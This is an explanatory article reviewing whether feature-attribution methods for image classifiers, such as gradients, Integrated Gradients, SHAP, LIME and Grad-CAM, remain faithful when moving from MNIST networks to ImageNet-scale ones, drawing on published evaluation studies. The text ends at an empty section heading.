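# Do feature-attribution explanations stay faithful from small image classifiers to ImageNet-scale networks?

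## What is a feature attribution, and what would it mean for one to be faithful?

A feature attribution is a set of scores that measure how much each part of an input contributed to one output of a trained model. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels, and the output is the network's score for one class, such as "goldfish". Arranged in the shape of the image, the scores form a heatmap called an attribution map. Engineers use these maps to find out why a network misclassified a photograph, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to a recommendation.

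There are dozens of methods for computing the scores, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Ordinary datasets don't include the correct attribution for a network's decision, so researchers need another way to tell a faithful map, whose scores match what the network relies on, from one that merely looks right. Many methods and tests were first tried on small networks that read handwritten digits. The networks people most want to understand sort photographs into a thousand classes, and the findings from digits may not carry over to them.

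### Two sizes of classifier

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns one number per class. Layers of simple units do the work in between. Each unit adds up the activations of the layer below, weighted by numbers learned in training, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ:

a′ⱼ = σ( Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ )

Here the aᵢ are the activations of one layer, a′ⱼ is an activation in the next, w denotes the weights, and b is a constant offset. The usual choice of σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers process the feature maps of earlier ones, on progressively coarser grids. The last layer returns a raw score for each class, called a logit,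 and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. An attribution explains either a logit or a probability.

The standard datasets at the small and large ends of the scale are MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) ran the same attribution methods on both in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, and the table includes the networks they used.

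| | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 28 × 28, grey | 224 × 224, colour |
| Input values | 784 | 150,528 |
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Network | two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 128 units | ResNet-18, 18 layers deep |
| Typical picture | one digit on an empty background | an object in a scene |

That is 192 times as many input values and a hundred times as many classes. These almost never change one at a time, so the effect of size on attributions is hard to isolate. Moving from MNIST to ImageNet means larger images, a deeper network, more classes and backgrounds that may or may not matter, and a fall in some score between the two could come from any of these changes.

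Clutter alone can probably move the numbers a good deal. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, tested heatmaps on ImageNet photographs and on two collections of scenes, SUN397 and MIT Places. Image size was the same throughout. The real methods beat a random ordering of image regions by a much smaller margin on the scenes, which the researchers put down to clutter: a picture of a kitchen has evidence for "kitchen" almost everywhere, so a random guess about where to look isn't a bad one. (The scenes also went through a different network from the ImageNet photographs, so even this comparison isn't clean.)

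### Eight ways to score a pixel

Write f(x) for the output to be explained, xᵢ for the value of input i, d for the number of inputs and φᵢ for the score of input i. The simplest score is the **gradient**:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

It measures how fast the output changes when input i changes a little, and one backward pass through the network yields it for every pixel at once. But a rate of change is not a contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a model that predicts capital from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, which is what an investor needs to know when deciding where to put the next dollar. Suppose, though, that the investor put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The first then accounts for $105,000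 of the $115,000 total. **Gradient times input** recovers this:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Both scores fail where the network's response has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey's example is f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), a curve that climbs steeply from zero and then flattens. At x = 1 the output has risen by 0.993, all of it thanks to x, and yet the gradient there is only 0.034. **Integrated Gradients**, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, gets around this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input:

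φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

On the curve above, Integrated Gradients returns the full 0.993. In general, its scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness. Here x′ is the baseline, an input that represents "nothing there"; for images it is usually black. Sarpong and Commey show how much the choice of baseline matters with the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Starting from (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input ½. Starting from (1, 0), it gives all the credit to x₂. Both results are correct, because each explains the change from a different baseline.

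**SmoothGrad** deals with another weakness of gradients, which can jump about between nearly identical images. It averages the gradient over copies of the image with random noise ε added:

φᵢ = E[ ∂f(x + ε)/∂xᵢ ]

This average is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of f, so strictly speaking SmoothGrad explains a slightly different function from the one the network computes. (Many implementations average absolute values instead, and then the identity no longer holds.)

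**Grad-CAM** leaves the pixels alone and works on the feature maps of a chosen layer. Let Aᵏ be the k-th feature map and αₖ the average of ∂f/∂Aᵏ over all positions in that map. Then

map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖAᵏ )

The method weights each feature map by how much the class score responds to it on average, adds the weighted maps together and sets negative values to zero. It then stretches the resulting coarse grid to the size of the image. The feature maps usually come from the last convolutional layer, and the choice of layer matters more as networks get deeper.

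The remaining methods need no gradients. **Occlusion** covers a patch p with a neutral colour and records the loss:

φₚ = f(x) − f(x with p covered)

Patch size matters here. In Ancona and colleagues' example photograph, the map settled on the main subject only when the patches were large.

**LIME** first divides the image into superpixels, groups of neighbouring, similar pixels. It then blanks out random subsets of them, records the outputs and fits a linear model to the results. With zᵢ = 1 if superpixel i stays and 0 if it goes, LIME picks the φ that minimise

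Σ_z π(z) · ( f(z) − φ₀ − Σᵢφᵢzᵢ )²

plus a penalty that keeps the number of non-zero scores small. Here f(z) is the output on the partly blanked image, and π(z) gives more weight to versions close to the original.

**SHAP** takes its scores from game theory, where Shapley proposed in 1953 a way to split a joint payoff among players. Add the features one at a time in random order, note how much the output changes when feature i arrives, and average over all orders. With v(S) for the output when only the features in S are present, this comes to

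φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. There are 2ᵈ sets of features to evaluate, which becomes infeasible at around twenty features, so even the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit are far out of reach. In practice KernelSHAP, a common variant, samples subsets and solves LIME's regression with a special weighting π that makes the coefficients come out as Shapley values. On photographs it usually scores superpixels.

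### Faithful, plausible, robust

Most of this literature relies on a distinction from work on language. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, how convincing it is to people. They argue that no test of faithfulness should involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations wouldn't need them.

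An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

For images, localisation tests check whether a map's high scores fall on the object, which is a flawed measure of faithfulness because the network may also use evidence outside the object. In one common version, the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies inside a box that a person drew around the object. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a photo of a car on a road. If the network recognises cars partly by the road, a faithful map highlights the road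 and loses marks on the localisation test. Samek and colleagues make a similar point with a handwritten 3. It differs from an 8 partly because it has no strokes on the left, so a map that covers only the ink would miss some of the evidence.

Robustness is also a separate property. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure it with Max-Sensitivity, the largest change in the scores when the input moves by at most r:

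Max-Sensitivity = max over ‖y − x‖ ≤ r of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖

Low values indicate robustness, but as Yeh and colleagues note, a method that returns the same map for every image scores a perfect zero. Robustness can still be worth having, because if a network responds the same way to two nearly identical inputs, it presumably processed them the same way, and the explanations should match. This argument depends on that assumption. If a network responds erratically to tiny changes, a faithful map of its gradient must be erratic too. Even so, Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing improved both robustness and agreement with the network's behaviour in most of their cases.

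Jacovi and Goldberg add two cautions relevant to scale. First, a heatmap can be fully faithful only if the parts of the input contribute independently of one another, an assumption they report without endorsing. Second, because any explanation simplifies, someone can always find an input where it fails. They therefore propose asking how faithful a method is, and on which models and inputs, instead of whether it is faithful at all. A method could then be described as faithful on MNIST but less so on ImageNet. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly and the stand-ins they use rest on different assumptions.

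### Four tests that need no human judge

The oldest of the common stand-ins is the deletion test. Samek and colleagues ranked regions of the image by score, replaced them with random colours from the top down, and watched the output. They used blocks of 9 × 9 pixels, stopped after a hundred blocks (15.7% of the image) and compared each method with a random order. In the form that Gevaert and colleagues use,

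Deletion = (1/L) · Σₖ f(x without its k highest-scored features), for k = 1 to L

A low value means that the output fell quickly, so the ranking found what mattered. Petsiuk and colleagues added the reverse, the insertion test, which starts from a blank or blurred image and puts the highest-scored pixels back first:

Insertion = (1/L) · Σₖ f(blank image plus the k highest-scored features of x), for k = 1 to L

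A higher insertion score is better, but the canvas to which pixels are added can affect the score. Petsiuk and colleagues preferred a blurred canvas because a classifier can mistake an oval patch of photograph on a plain grey background for a balloon.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) also reports that sharp maps tend to do well on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. It favors deletion for a different reason: deletion starts from the real image and at first stays near it, while insertion starts from an arbitrary canvas far from it. In both tests, most of the intermediate images are unlike anything in the training set, which becomes a serious problem on large photographs.

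Deletion and insertion look only at the order of the scores. Ancona and colleagues proposed a test of their size. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n features,

Σ φᵢ over i in S = f(x) − f(x without S)

Occlusion of single pixels satisfies this for n = 1 by construction, and Integrated Gradients satisfies it for n = d, where it is just completeness. None of the methods in their comparison satisfies it for every n unless the network behaves like a linear function. So in practice the test draws a hundred random sets of n features and reports the correlation between the two sides. (In spite of the name, it has nothing to do with Max-Sensitivity.)

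Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues, generalises the idea. Subtract a random perturbation I from the input, compare the change that the scores predict with the change that occurs, and average the squared error:

Infidelity = E[ ( Σᵢ Iᵢφᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ]

Lower Infidelity is better. The formula treats φ as a rate, like the gradient, so attribution scores that already include the size of the input need rescaling first. Proofs show which attribution scores minimize Infidelity for certain perturbations. If the perturbations are tiny changes to single pixels, the best scores are the gradient. If they set one pixel at a time to zero, the best scores are occlusion's, and if they set randomly chosen subsets of pixels to zero, with a certain distribution over subsets, the best are the Shapley values (in both cases after the same rescaling). The choice of perturbation therefore largely determines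 which method does best.

A bad score on one of these tests may reflect a flaw in the method, a flaw in the network, or the odd-looking images that the test creates. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate these causes, so they argued from axioms such as completeness instead.

### Two functions small enough to check by hand

A simple example is a "network" with four inputs, f = 3a + 2b − d, evaluated where a, b, c and d all equal 1. The output is 4, and c has no effect on it. Removing an input here means setting it to zero. The gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and SHAP all give the same scores: 3 for a, 2 for b, 0 for c and −1 for d. Here is the deletion test for several orders of removal.

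| Order of removal | Output after each step | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d (by score) | 1, −1, −1, 0 | −0.25 |
| a, b, d, c (by size, ignoring sign) | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| random order, on average | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.5 |
| d, c, b, a (reversed) | 5, 5, 3, 0 | 3.25 |

The correct ranking does best, and a method that discards the sign does slightly worse because it puts d ahead of c. But the test is easy to satisfy because it depends only on the order of the scores. Scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 produce the same order, and so the same −0.25, even though they treat d as raising the output when it lowers it. Sensitivity-1 detects this error, because removing d alone raises the output by 1, while those scores predict a fall of 1.

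For f = max(a, b) at a = b = 1, with the same zero baseline, removing either input alone leaves the output at 1 because the other input is still 1. Occlusion therefore gives both inputs a score of 0, even though removing them together takes the output from 1 to 0. SHAP gives each ½, because whichever input is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and each comes first half the time. The deletion test gives the same result whether a or b is removed first, since the output is 1 after the first removal and 0 after the second.

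No set of scores here can satisfy both Sensitivity-1, which requires each score to be 0, and Sensitivity-2, which requires them to add up to 1.

The methods disagree more if a increases slightly to 1.01 while b stays at 1. Because a is now the larger input along the whole straight line from zero, Integrated Gradients gives a the full 1.01 and b nothing. The SHAP values barely change, at 0.51 for a and 0.50 for b. Occlusion gives a 0.01 and b zero. b wasn't needed for this output, but it would have produced nearly the same output by itself, and we have to choose which of those facts an attribution should report. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case with the minimum of two inputs, where Integrated Gradients credits only the smaller input and Shapley values split the credit evenly. They call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

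Real networks do this too. Ancona and colleagues removed pixels one at a time from an MNIST zero. At first, following the ranking from single-pixel occlusion changed the output more, but after about twenty pixels, following the ranking from Integrated Gradients did. They suggested that many pixels in the middle of the digit are redundant, so no single one looks important until several have been removed. Photographs should have far more of this redundancy. Yeh and colleagues warn that removing scattered pixels loses very little information because their neighbours remain, and they suggest removing whole squares. If photographs are more redundant, the definitions of importance should disagree more as images grow, even if each method still measures its own definition equally well.

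### What "staying faithful" could mean

The simplest reading of "stay faithful" is that a method gets the same score on a large network as on a small one, but this is the least useful reading because raw scores also depend on the images and the network. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) gives insertion and deletion scores for the same methods on MNIST and ImageNet. From MNIST to ImageNet, Integrated Gradients' insertion score (higher is better) fell from 0.973 to 0.27 and its deletion score (lower is better) fell from 0.126 to 0.029, so the method appears to get worse on one measure and better on the other. The survey attributes the drop in insertion to larger images holding more information, which means more pixels have to be restored before the network recognises anything. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, Samek and colleagues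 saw deletion results improve along with the classifier's accuracy during training.

A better reading is that a method should keep its margin over a random baseline, which is a map of random scores put through the same test on the same images. Anything that makes the test harder or easier on photographs then affects both the method and the baseline. Gevaert and colleagues make this comparison, testing whether the gap is statistically significant for each method and metric. The control is imperfect because, as the scene photographs suggested, a random map does better when evidence is spread across the image, so the gap can shrink without any fault in the method.

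The ranking of methods might also stay the same, which is what matters to someone who picks a method on MNIST and then uses it on a large network. The survey's insertion scores give some reason to doubt that it does. LIME scored lower than Integrated Gradients on MNIST (0.807 to 0.973) but higher on ImageNet (0.34 to 0.27), though the ImageNet difference is weak evidence because both averages have a spread of more than 0.2. Even if the ranking were stable, all the methods could fall towards the random baseline, and the best of them would still be useless.

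## What happens when the same methods are tested on MNIST and on ImageNet?

Gevaert and colleagues ran 14 attribution methods on eight datasets, including MNIST and ImageNet. On small images, most methods beat a map of random scores on nearly every test, but on photographs, a method that did well on some tests often did badly on others. Their study is the main evidence on what changes with scale, but it can't show why the results changed, because the networks differed as well as the images.

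### Fourteen methods, eight datasets

| Images | Datasets | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | MNIST, FashionMNIST (clothes) | two convolutional layers | most methods beat random scores on nearly all tests |
| 32 × 32, colour | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet-20 | methods split on both CIFAR sets; on SVHN several win on every test |
| 224 × 224, colour | ImageNet, Caltech-256, Places-365 (scenes) | ResNet-18 | methods split on all three |

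The researchers took 256 correctly classified images from each dataset, which keeps the networks' mistakes out of the results. For each method and test they then ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This takes the difference between the method's score and the random map's score on every image, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the wins outweigh the losses. They counted a win as significant at p < 0.01. (With well over a hundred such tests per dataset, one or two would come out significant by luck.)

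Besides the tests already described, they used Minimal Subset, which counts how many of the highest-scored pixels have to go before the predicted class changes, and IROF, a deletion test that removes whole segments of the image, about a hundred in all. On the large photographs they added Impact Coverage. For this they pasted in a patch designed to make the network change its answer, and compared the patch P with an equal number of top-scored pixels T:

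Impact Coverage = |T ∩ P| / |T ∪ P|

A value of 1 means that the map picked out exactly the patch that fooled the network.

Some of the methods are new here too. **DeepLIFT** runs the network on the image and on a reference input, such as a black square. It then works backwards through the layers as a gradient does, but at each unit it replaces the slope of σ with the average slope between the two runs:

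( σ(z) − σ(z̄) ) / ( z − z̄ )

Here z is the unit's summed input for the image, and z̄ is its summed input for the reference. **DeepSHAP** averages DeepLIFT over several reference images to approximate Shapley values. **Expected Gradients** averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from the training set.

On all three sets of large photographs, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did well on tests where DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients did badly, and vice versa. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that this is due to the resolution of the maps. Grad-CAM stretches a coarse grid over the image (7 × 7 cells for ResNet-18, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels), and KernelSHAP scores whole superpixels, while the other three methods score single pixels. The Impact Coverage results fit this explanation, because Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP clearly beat all other methods there and the target is a patch,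 which is compact enough for a coarse map to cover.

I doubt that grain is the whole story, though.

In a direct comparison on ImageNet, Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP on most tests but lost clearly on Minimal Subset and IROF. The IROF loss is surprising because IROF removes whole image segments, which should favor Grad-CAM's coarse maps.

The size of the drop is harder to establish because Gevaert and colleagues report each method's median lead over the random map divided by the lead of the best method on the same test. The best method on each dataset therefore gets a 1, even if the best lead on ImageNet is far smaller than on MNIST. The results show that methods beat random scores less consistently on photographs, but not whether their margins shrank.

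The ranking of methods did change. DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP have similar median scores throughout, so the researchers counted the images on which each method did better. On MNIST, DeepLIFT did better on a majority of images for almost all tests. On CIFAR-10 the two were close, and on ImageNet DeepSHAP did better on roughly 60 to 80% of images for most tests. Choosing between them based on MNIST would therefore favor DeepLIFT, which needs less computation but does worse on most ImageNet images in most tests. A possible reason, which the study doesn't test, is that an empty background is a natural reference for a digit, whereas photographs have no single equivalent, so averaging over several references helps.

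Gevaert and colleagues also measured whether a test ranks the methods the same way from one image to the next, using Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means identical rankings on every image, and 0 means random rankings. For most tests, rankings were most consistent on MNIST and FashionMNIST. Consistency showed no clear pattern between the medium and large images, so it doesn't simply fall as images grow. When consistency is low, a few example heatmaps are a poor basis for choosing a method.

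### Wrong signs and unsteady maps

Five years earlier, Ancona and colleagues ran their Sensitivity-n test on small MNIST networks, a small CIFAR-10 network and Inception V3, a deep ImageNet network. They averaged the correlation over about a thousand images per dataset and varied n, the number of pixels in each set, from one to about 80% of the image. They reported the results as curves, not as a single score per dataset. In every experiment, the correlation for single-pixel occlusion fell as n grew, but on simple networks it stayed fairly high even for medium-sized sets of pixels.

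On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting the sign of a contribution, often marking evidence against the class as evidence for it, or the reverse. Their heatmaps also looked speckled. The sign errors make the explanations unfaithful, and a deletion test can miss them.

Yeh and colleagues measured Max-Sensitivity and Infidelity on 50 images from each of three datasets. The table gives their results for scores multiplied by the input. Lower is better for both measures. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but passes only positive signals back through the ReLUs, and Square is the map that minimises Infidelity when the perturbation removes random squares.

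| Method | Max-Sensitivity: MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Infidelity: MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Gradient + SmoothGrad | 0.28 | 1.15 | 0.59 | 1.89 | 13.94 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients + SmoothGrad | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 1.72 | 15.90 | 0.23 |
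| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 1.18 | 1.09 | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.15 |
| Guided Backpropagation + SmoothGrad | 0.29 | 1.15 | 0.41 | 1.88 | 13.93 | 0.15 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.35 | 0.93 | – | 1.20 | 5.78 | – |
| Square | 0.24 | 0.99 | 1.33 | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

The Max-Sensitivity columns are roughly comparable because Yeh and colleagues first scaled every map to length 1. The distance m between two such maps is at most 2 and corresponds to a cosine similarity of 1 − m²/2. For the gradient, this similarity is about 0.84 on MNIST and 0.33 on ImageNet. So a change of at most 0.1 per input value leaves the MNIST map mostly intact but greatly alters the ImageNet one. The true worst case on ImageNet is probably worse, since Yeh and colleagues tried only 50 random changes per image and there are far more directions to search.

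SmoothGrad made the gradient's maps steadier on both MNIST and ImageNet, roughly halving their Max-Sensitivity. It also made them more accurate on MNIST, cutting Infidelity by about a fifth, but Infidelity barely fell on ImageNet.

The KernelSHAP scores are missing, even though Gevaert and colleagues found KernelSHAP to be among the better methods on photographs, because the two studies defined features differently. Yeh and colleagues tried blocks of 2 × 2 pixels on ImageNet and got only noise, because the regression had far too many scores to estimate. Gevaert and colleagues segmented the image first, which left far fewer scores to estimate.

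### Which scores can cross datasets?

The gradient's Infidelity is about a tenth as large on ImageNet as on MNIST, but this doesn't show that the gradient is more accurate on ImageNet. Infidelity is a squared error in the units of the network's output, and it grows with the size of the output changes that the explanation has to predict. Yeh and colleagues removed squares of up to 10 × 10 pixels on MNIST, 15 × 15 on CIFAR-10 and 30 × 30 on ImageNet. The largest square covers 13% of an MNIST image and 22% of a CIFAR-10 image, but under 2% of a 224 × 224 photograph. Removing so little of the picture usually changes the output less, so the error can be smaller even if the explanation is no better.

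A fairer comparison needs a common yardstick. Write S for the output change that the scores predict and Δ for the change that occurs. Yeh and colleagues rescaled each map by the best constant before computing Infidelity, which gives

Infidelity = E[Δ²] − ( E[SΔ] )² / E[S²]

The worst possible value is E[Δ²], the score of a map that predicts nothing. Dividing by it would put every dataset's scores on a scale from 0 to 1, but the published table doesn't include E[Δ²].

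It does include Square, which comes close to the lowest Infidelity any map can reach. The gradient's Infidelity is about 5 times Square's on MNIST, 7 times on CIFAR-10 and 6 times on ImageNet (the last figure is rough because it is calculated from 0.04, a rounded number). By this measure, the gradient's faithfulness does not consistently decline with size. The ranking of the methods does change, however. Integrated Gradients does better than Guided Backpropagation on MNIST but worse on ImageNet. Square also goes from being the steadiest map on MNIST to the least steady on ImageNet.

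Raw deletion and insertion scores have the same problem as Infidelity, especially when they average logits, whose range differs between networks. Correlations such as Sensitivity-n have no units, but a hundred random subsets sample a photograph much more thinly than a digit, so Gevaert and colleagues devised a version that removes segments. Comparisons made within each dataset, such as the share of images on which one method beats another, are the most useful across datasets. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, likewise treat the raw values of these tests as having little meaning by themselves. They checked how ten tests responded to small and large disturbances on MNIST, two MNIST variants and ImageNet, and found that the tests' relative performance was much the same across datasets.

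### A score that seems to improve with scale

The results in *A-FMI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) seem to point the other way. Its scores recovered the correct class for 86.9% of MNIST images and 88.4% of ImageNet images. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on MNIST and 0.1% on ImageNet, so accuracy rose from about 9 times chance to nearly 900 times.

A-FMI is a relative of Grad-CAM that weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer with DeepLIFT's average slopes instead of gradients. Zhang and colleagues explain the choice with a small function, F(a) = ReLU(2 − ReLU(1 − a)). At a = 2 its gradient is zero, even though F rises from 1 to 2 as a goes from 0 to 2. With a = 0 as the reference, the average slope is ½ at the inner ReLU and 1 at the outer one, and the two minus signs cancel. The modified gradient is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in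 a recovers the full rise of 1. Averaged over all positions in feature map k, the modified gradient for class c gives that map's importance, FMIₖ. With Āᵏ for the feature map of a black reference image, the attribution map is

map = Σₖ FMIₖ · (Aᵏ − Āᵏ)

To test the importances, the researchers listed them for each training image, using the image's own class. They averaged the lists within each class to get a prototype, then assigned each validation image to the class whose prototype pointed in the most similar direction. They used VGG19 for ImageNet and a simple convolutional network for MNIST, and kept only images the network had classified correctly.

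They also computed each validation image's list for its own class, so the list already depends on the correct label. In a network with a single linear layer after the feature maps, the importance of a feature map for "goldfish" is just the average of its weights for "goldfish", whatever the image. Every goldfish list would match the goldfish prototype perfectly, and the test would return 100% even if the images were random noise. ResNet-50 is such a network. VGG19 has several linear layers with ReLUs between them, so its lists vary from image to image, but much of the class information still comes from the weights.

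So 10% and 0.1% are the wrong baselines. A better one would be how often a list computed for class c matches the prototype for c when the image is noise or belongs to another class. Without that comparison, the two reported percentages mostly show that the importances differ between classes, not that they match what the network relied on in a given image.

Zhang and colleagues' insertion test is stronger evidence for A-FMI, though they ran it only on ImageNet. They restored the highest-scored pixels to a black image and measured the area under the accuracy curve. On VGG19, the area was 0.59 for A-FMI, 0.53 for Grad-CAM and 0.09 for random scores. On ResNet-50, A-FMI scored only slightly higher than Grad-CAM (0.65 versus 0.64), which they attribute to the network's single linear layer.

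### Is it the images or the network?

Testing the methods on a ResNet-18 trained on digits enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels, or on a small network trained on shrunken photographs, would help answer this. None of the studies above does either.

In Gevaert and colleagues' study, CIFAR-10 and SVHN have the same image size and number of classes, and the networks are of the same type. DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients beat random scores on every test on SVHN, while on CIFAR-10 the methods split much as they did on ImageNet. Size, class count and architecture can't explain that difference, which leaves the content of the images and what the network learned from them as possible explanations. Yeh and colleagues' gradient maps were also as unstable on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, although an ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixels. Most of the problems that appear between MNIST and ImageNet may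 therefore already be present on CIFAR-10.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, varied dataset and network separately, although all their networks were large. They ranked eight methods on aerial photographs, food photographs and ImageNet, using ResNet-18, Inception-v4 and VGG-19 on each dataset. They found strong correlations between rankings, defined as a Spearman correlation above 0.8, in 2 of 18 pairs when only the network changed and in 5 of 18 when only the dataset changed. In one deletion test on ImageNet, LRP, which distributes the output score back through the layers, came last with Inception-v4 but did much better with the other two networks.

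The standard is strict. With eight methods, rankings miss it if just two methods three ranks apart swap places. Even with the same dataset and network, removing the highest-scored pixels first and removing the lowest-scored first gave strongly correlated rankings in none of nine cases, so some of the instability comes from the tests. Still, both the images and the network seem to matter, and the gap between 2 and 5 out of 18 is too small to say which matters more.

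*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares convolutional networks with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate them through attention. One of its measures, Faithfulness Correlation, works like Sensitivity-n with a fixed subset size, here using 20 random subsets of 224 features. Average scores ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085 and did not differ significantly between methods (p = 0.57). Scores for single images had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25. Correlations computed from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers would have a standard deviation of about 0.23, so the results look much like sampling noise. On a related measure, Grad-CAM scored 0.229 with a ResNet and −0.093 with the transformer MaxViT-S.

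*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) comes closer to repeating the older comparisons. It tests eight attribution methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, but not on ImageNet. It uses VGG16 for the X-rays and a smaller convolutional network for MNIST and CIFAR-10, so image type and architecture again change together. The baseline also changes, from a black image for MNIST to the average test image for CIFAR-10 and the X-rays.

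## Do the tests of faithfulness still work on large images?

Deletion, insertion and Sensitivity-n all give the network images unlike its training data. This does little harm with digits, because a digit with part of a stroke painted black still looks like handwriting. But painting a tenth of a photograph's pixels black leaves a speckled image that doesn't look like any photograph. The network's output may then fall because of the speckles, regardless of which pixels they cover, so a faithful method can score poorly.

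### When random deletion wins

He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, ran ten methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They used a ResNet18 for all three, so the architecture stays fixed while the images change. (Tiny ImageNet pictures are only 64 × 64 pixels. The network received them at 224 × 224, with no more detail than before.)

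They applied three tests to the top tenth of the pixels in each map. The reduction test removes these pixels from the image, the synthesis test pastes them onto a black image, and the augmentation test adds them to an image of another class. The table gives the average change in the probability of the class, in percentage points, for the reduction and synthesis tests. SG-SQ-IG computes Integrated Gradients on noisy copies of the image and averages the squares of the results.

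| Method | Reduction (fall): MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Synthesis (rise): MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 1.0 | 64.6 | 67.4 | under 2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient | 20.8 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 58.1 | 51.4 | 67.3 | 82.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| SG-SQ-IG | 57.2 | 43.2 | 60.7 | 82.3 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Occlusion | 75.7 | 40.6 | 63.6 | 71.3 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
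| KernelSHAP | 62.7 | 30.0 | 43.0 | 61.0 | 15.3 | 11.0 |
| LIME | 62.3 | 27.2 | 43.0 | 60.9 | 13.1 | 10.8 |

On MNIST, both tests separate the methods from chance and from each other. On CIFAR-10, removing random pixels did more damage than removing pixels chosen by any of the ten methods. On Tiny ImageNet, only the plain gradient did more damage than random removal, by about one point. He et al. call this random dominance, and it persisted when they removed anywhere from 2% to 10% of the pixels.

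The contrast comes partly from MNIST's black background. Blackening random pixels barely changes an image that is already mostly black, so the random baseline is very easy to beat.

On the harder datasets, KernelSHAP and LIME come last on reduction and first on synthesis, although He and colleagues conclude that all methods perform similarly there. LIME scores superpixels, so its top tenth of pixels forms a few solid patches, and KernelSHAP's nearly identical results suggest that its top pixels do too. Removing a few patches leaves most of the photograph intact, while pasting them onto black gives the network something it can recognise. Gradient maps scatter their top pixels, which has the opposite effect on both tests. The two tests therefore partly measure the shape of the mask when they are used on photographs.

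The researchers ran a separate detector on the CIFAR-10 pictures to check whether the test images were out of distribution. It flagged 10.15% of the original images, 58.66% of the augmentation images, 64.24% of the reduction images and 99.99% of the synthesis images. The researchers say that being out of distribution is the probable cause of random dominance. The figures are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it, because the detector doesn't measure how much of the fall in output was due to the images being out of distribution.

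### Tests that follow a trend

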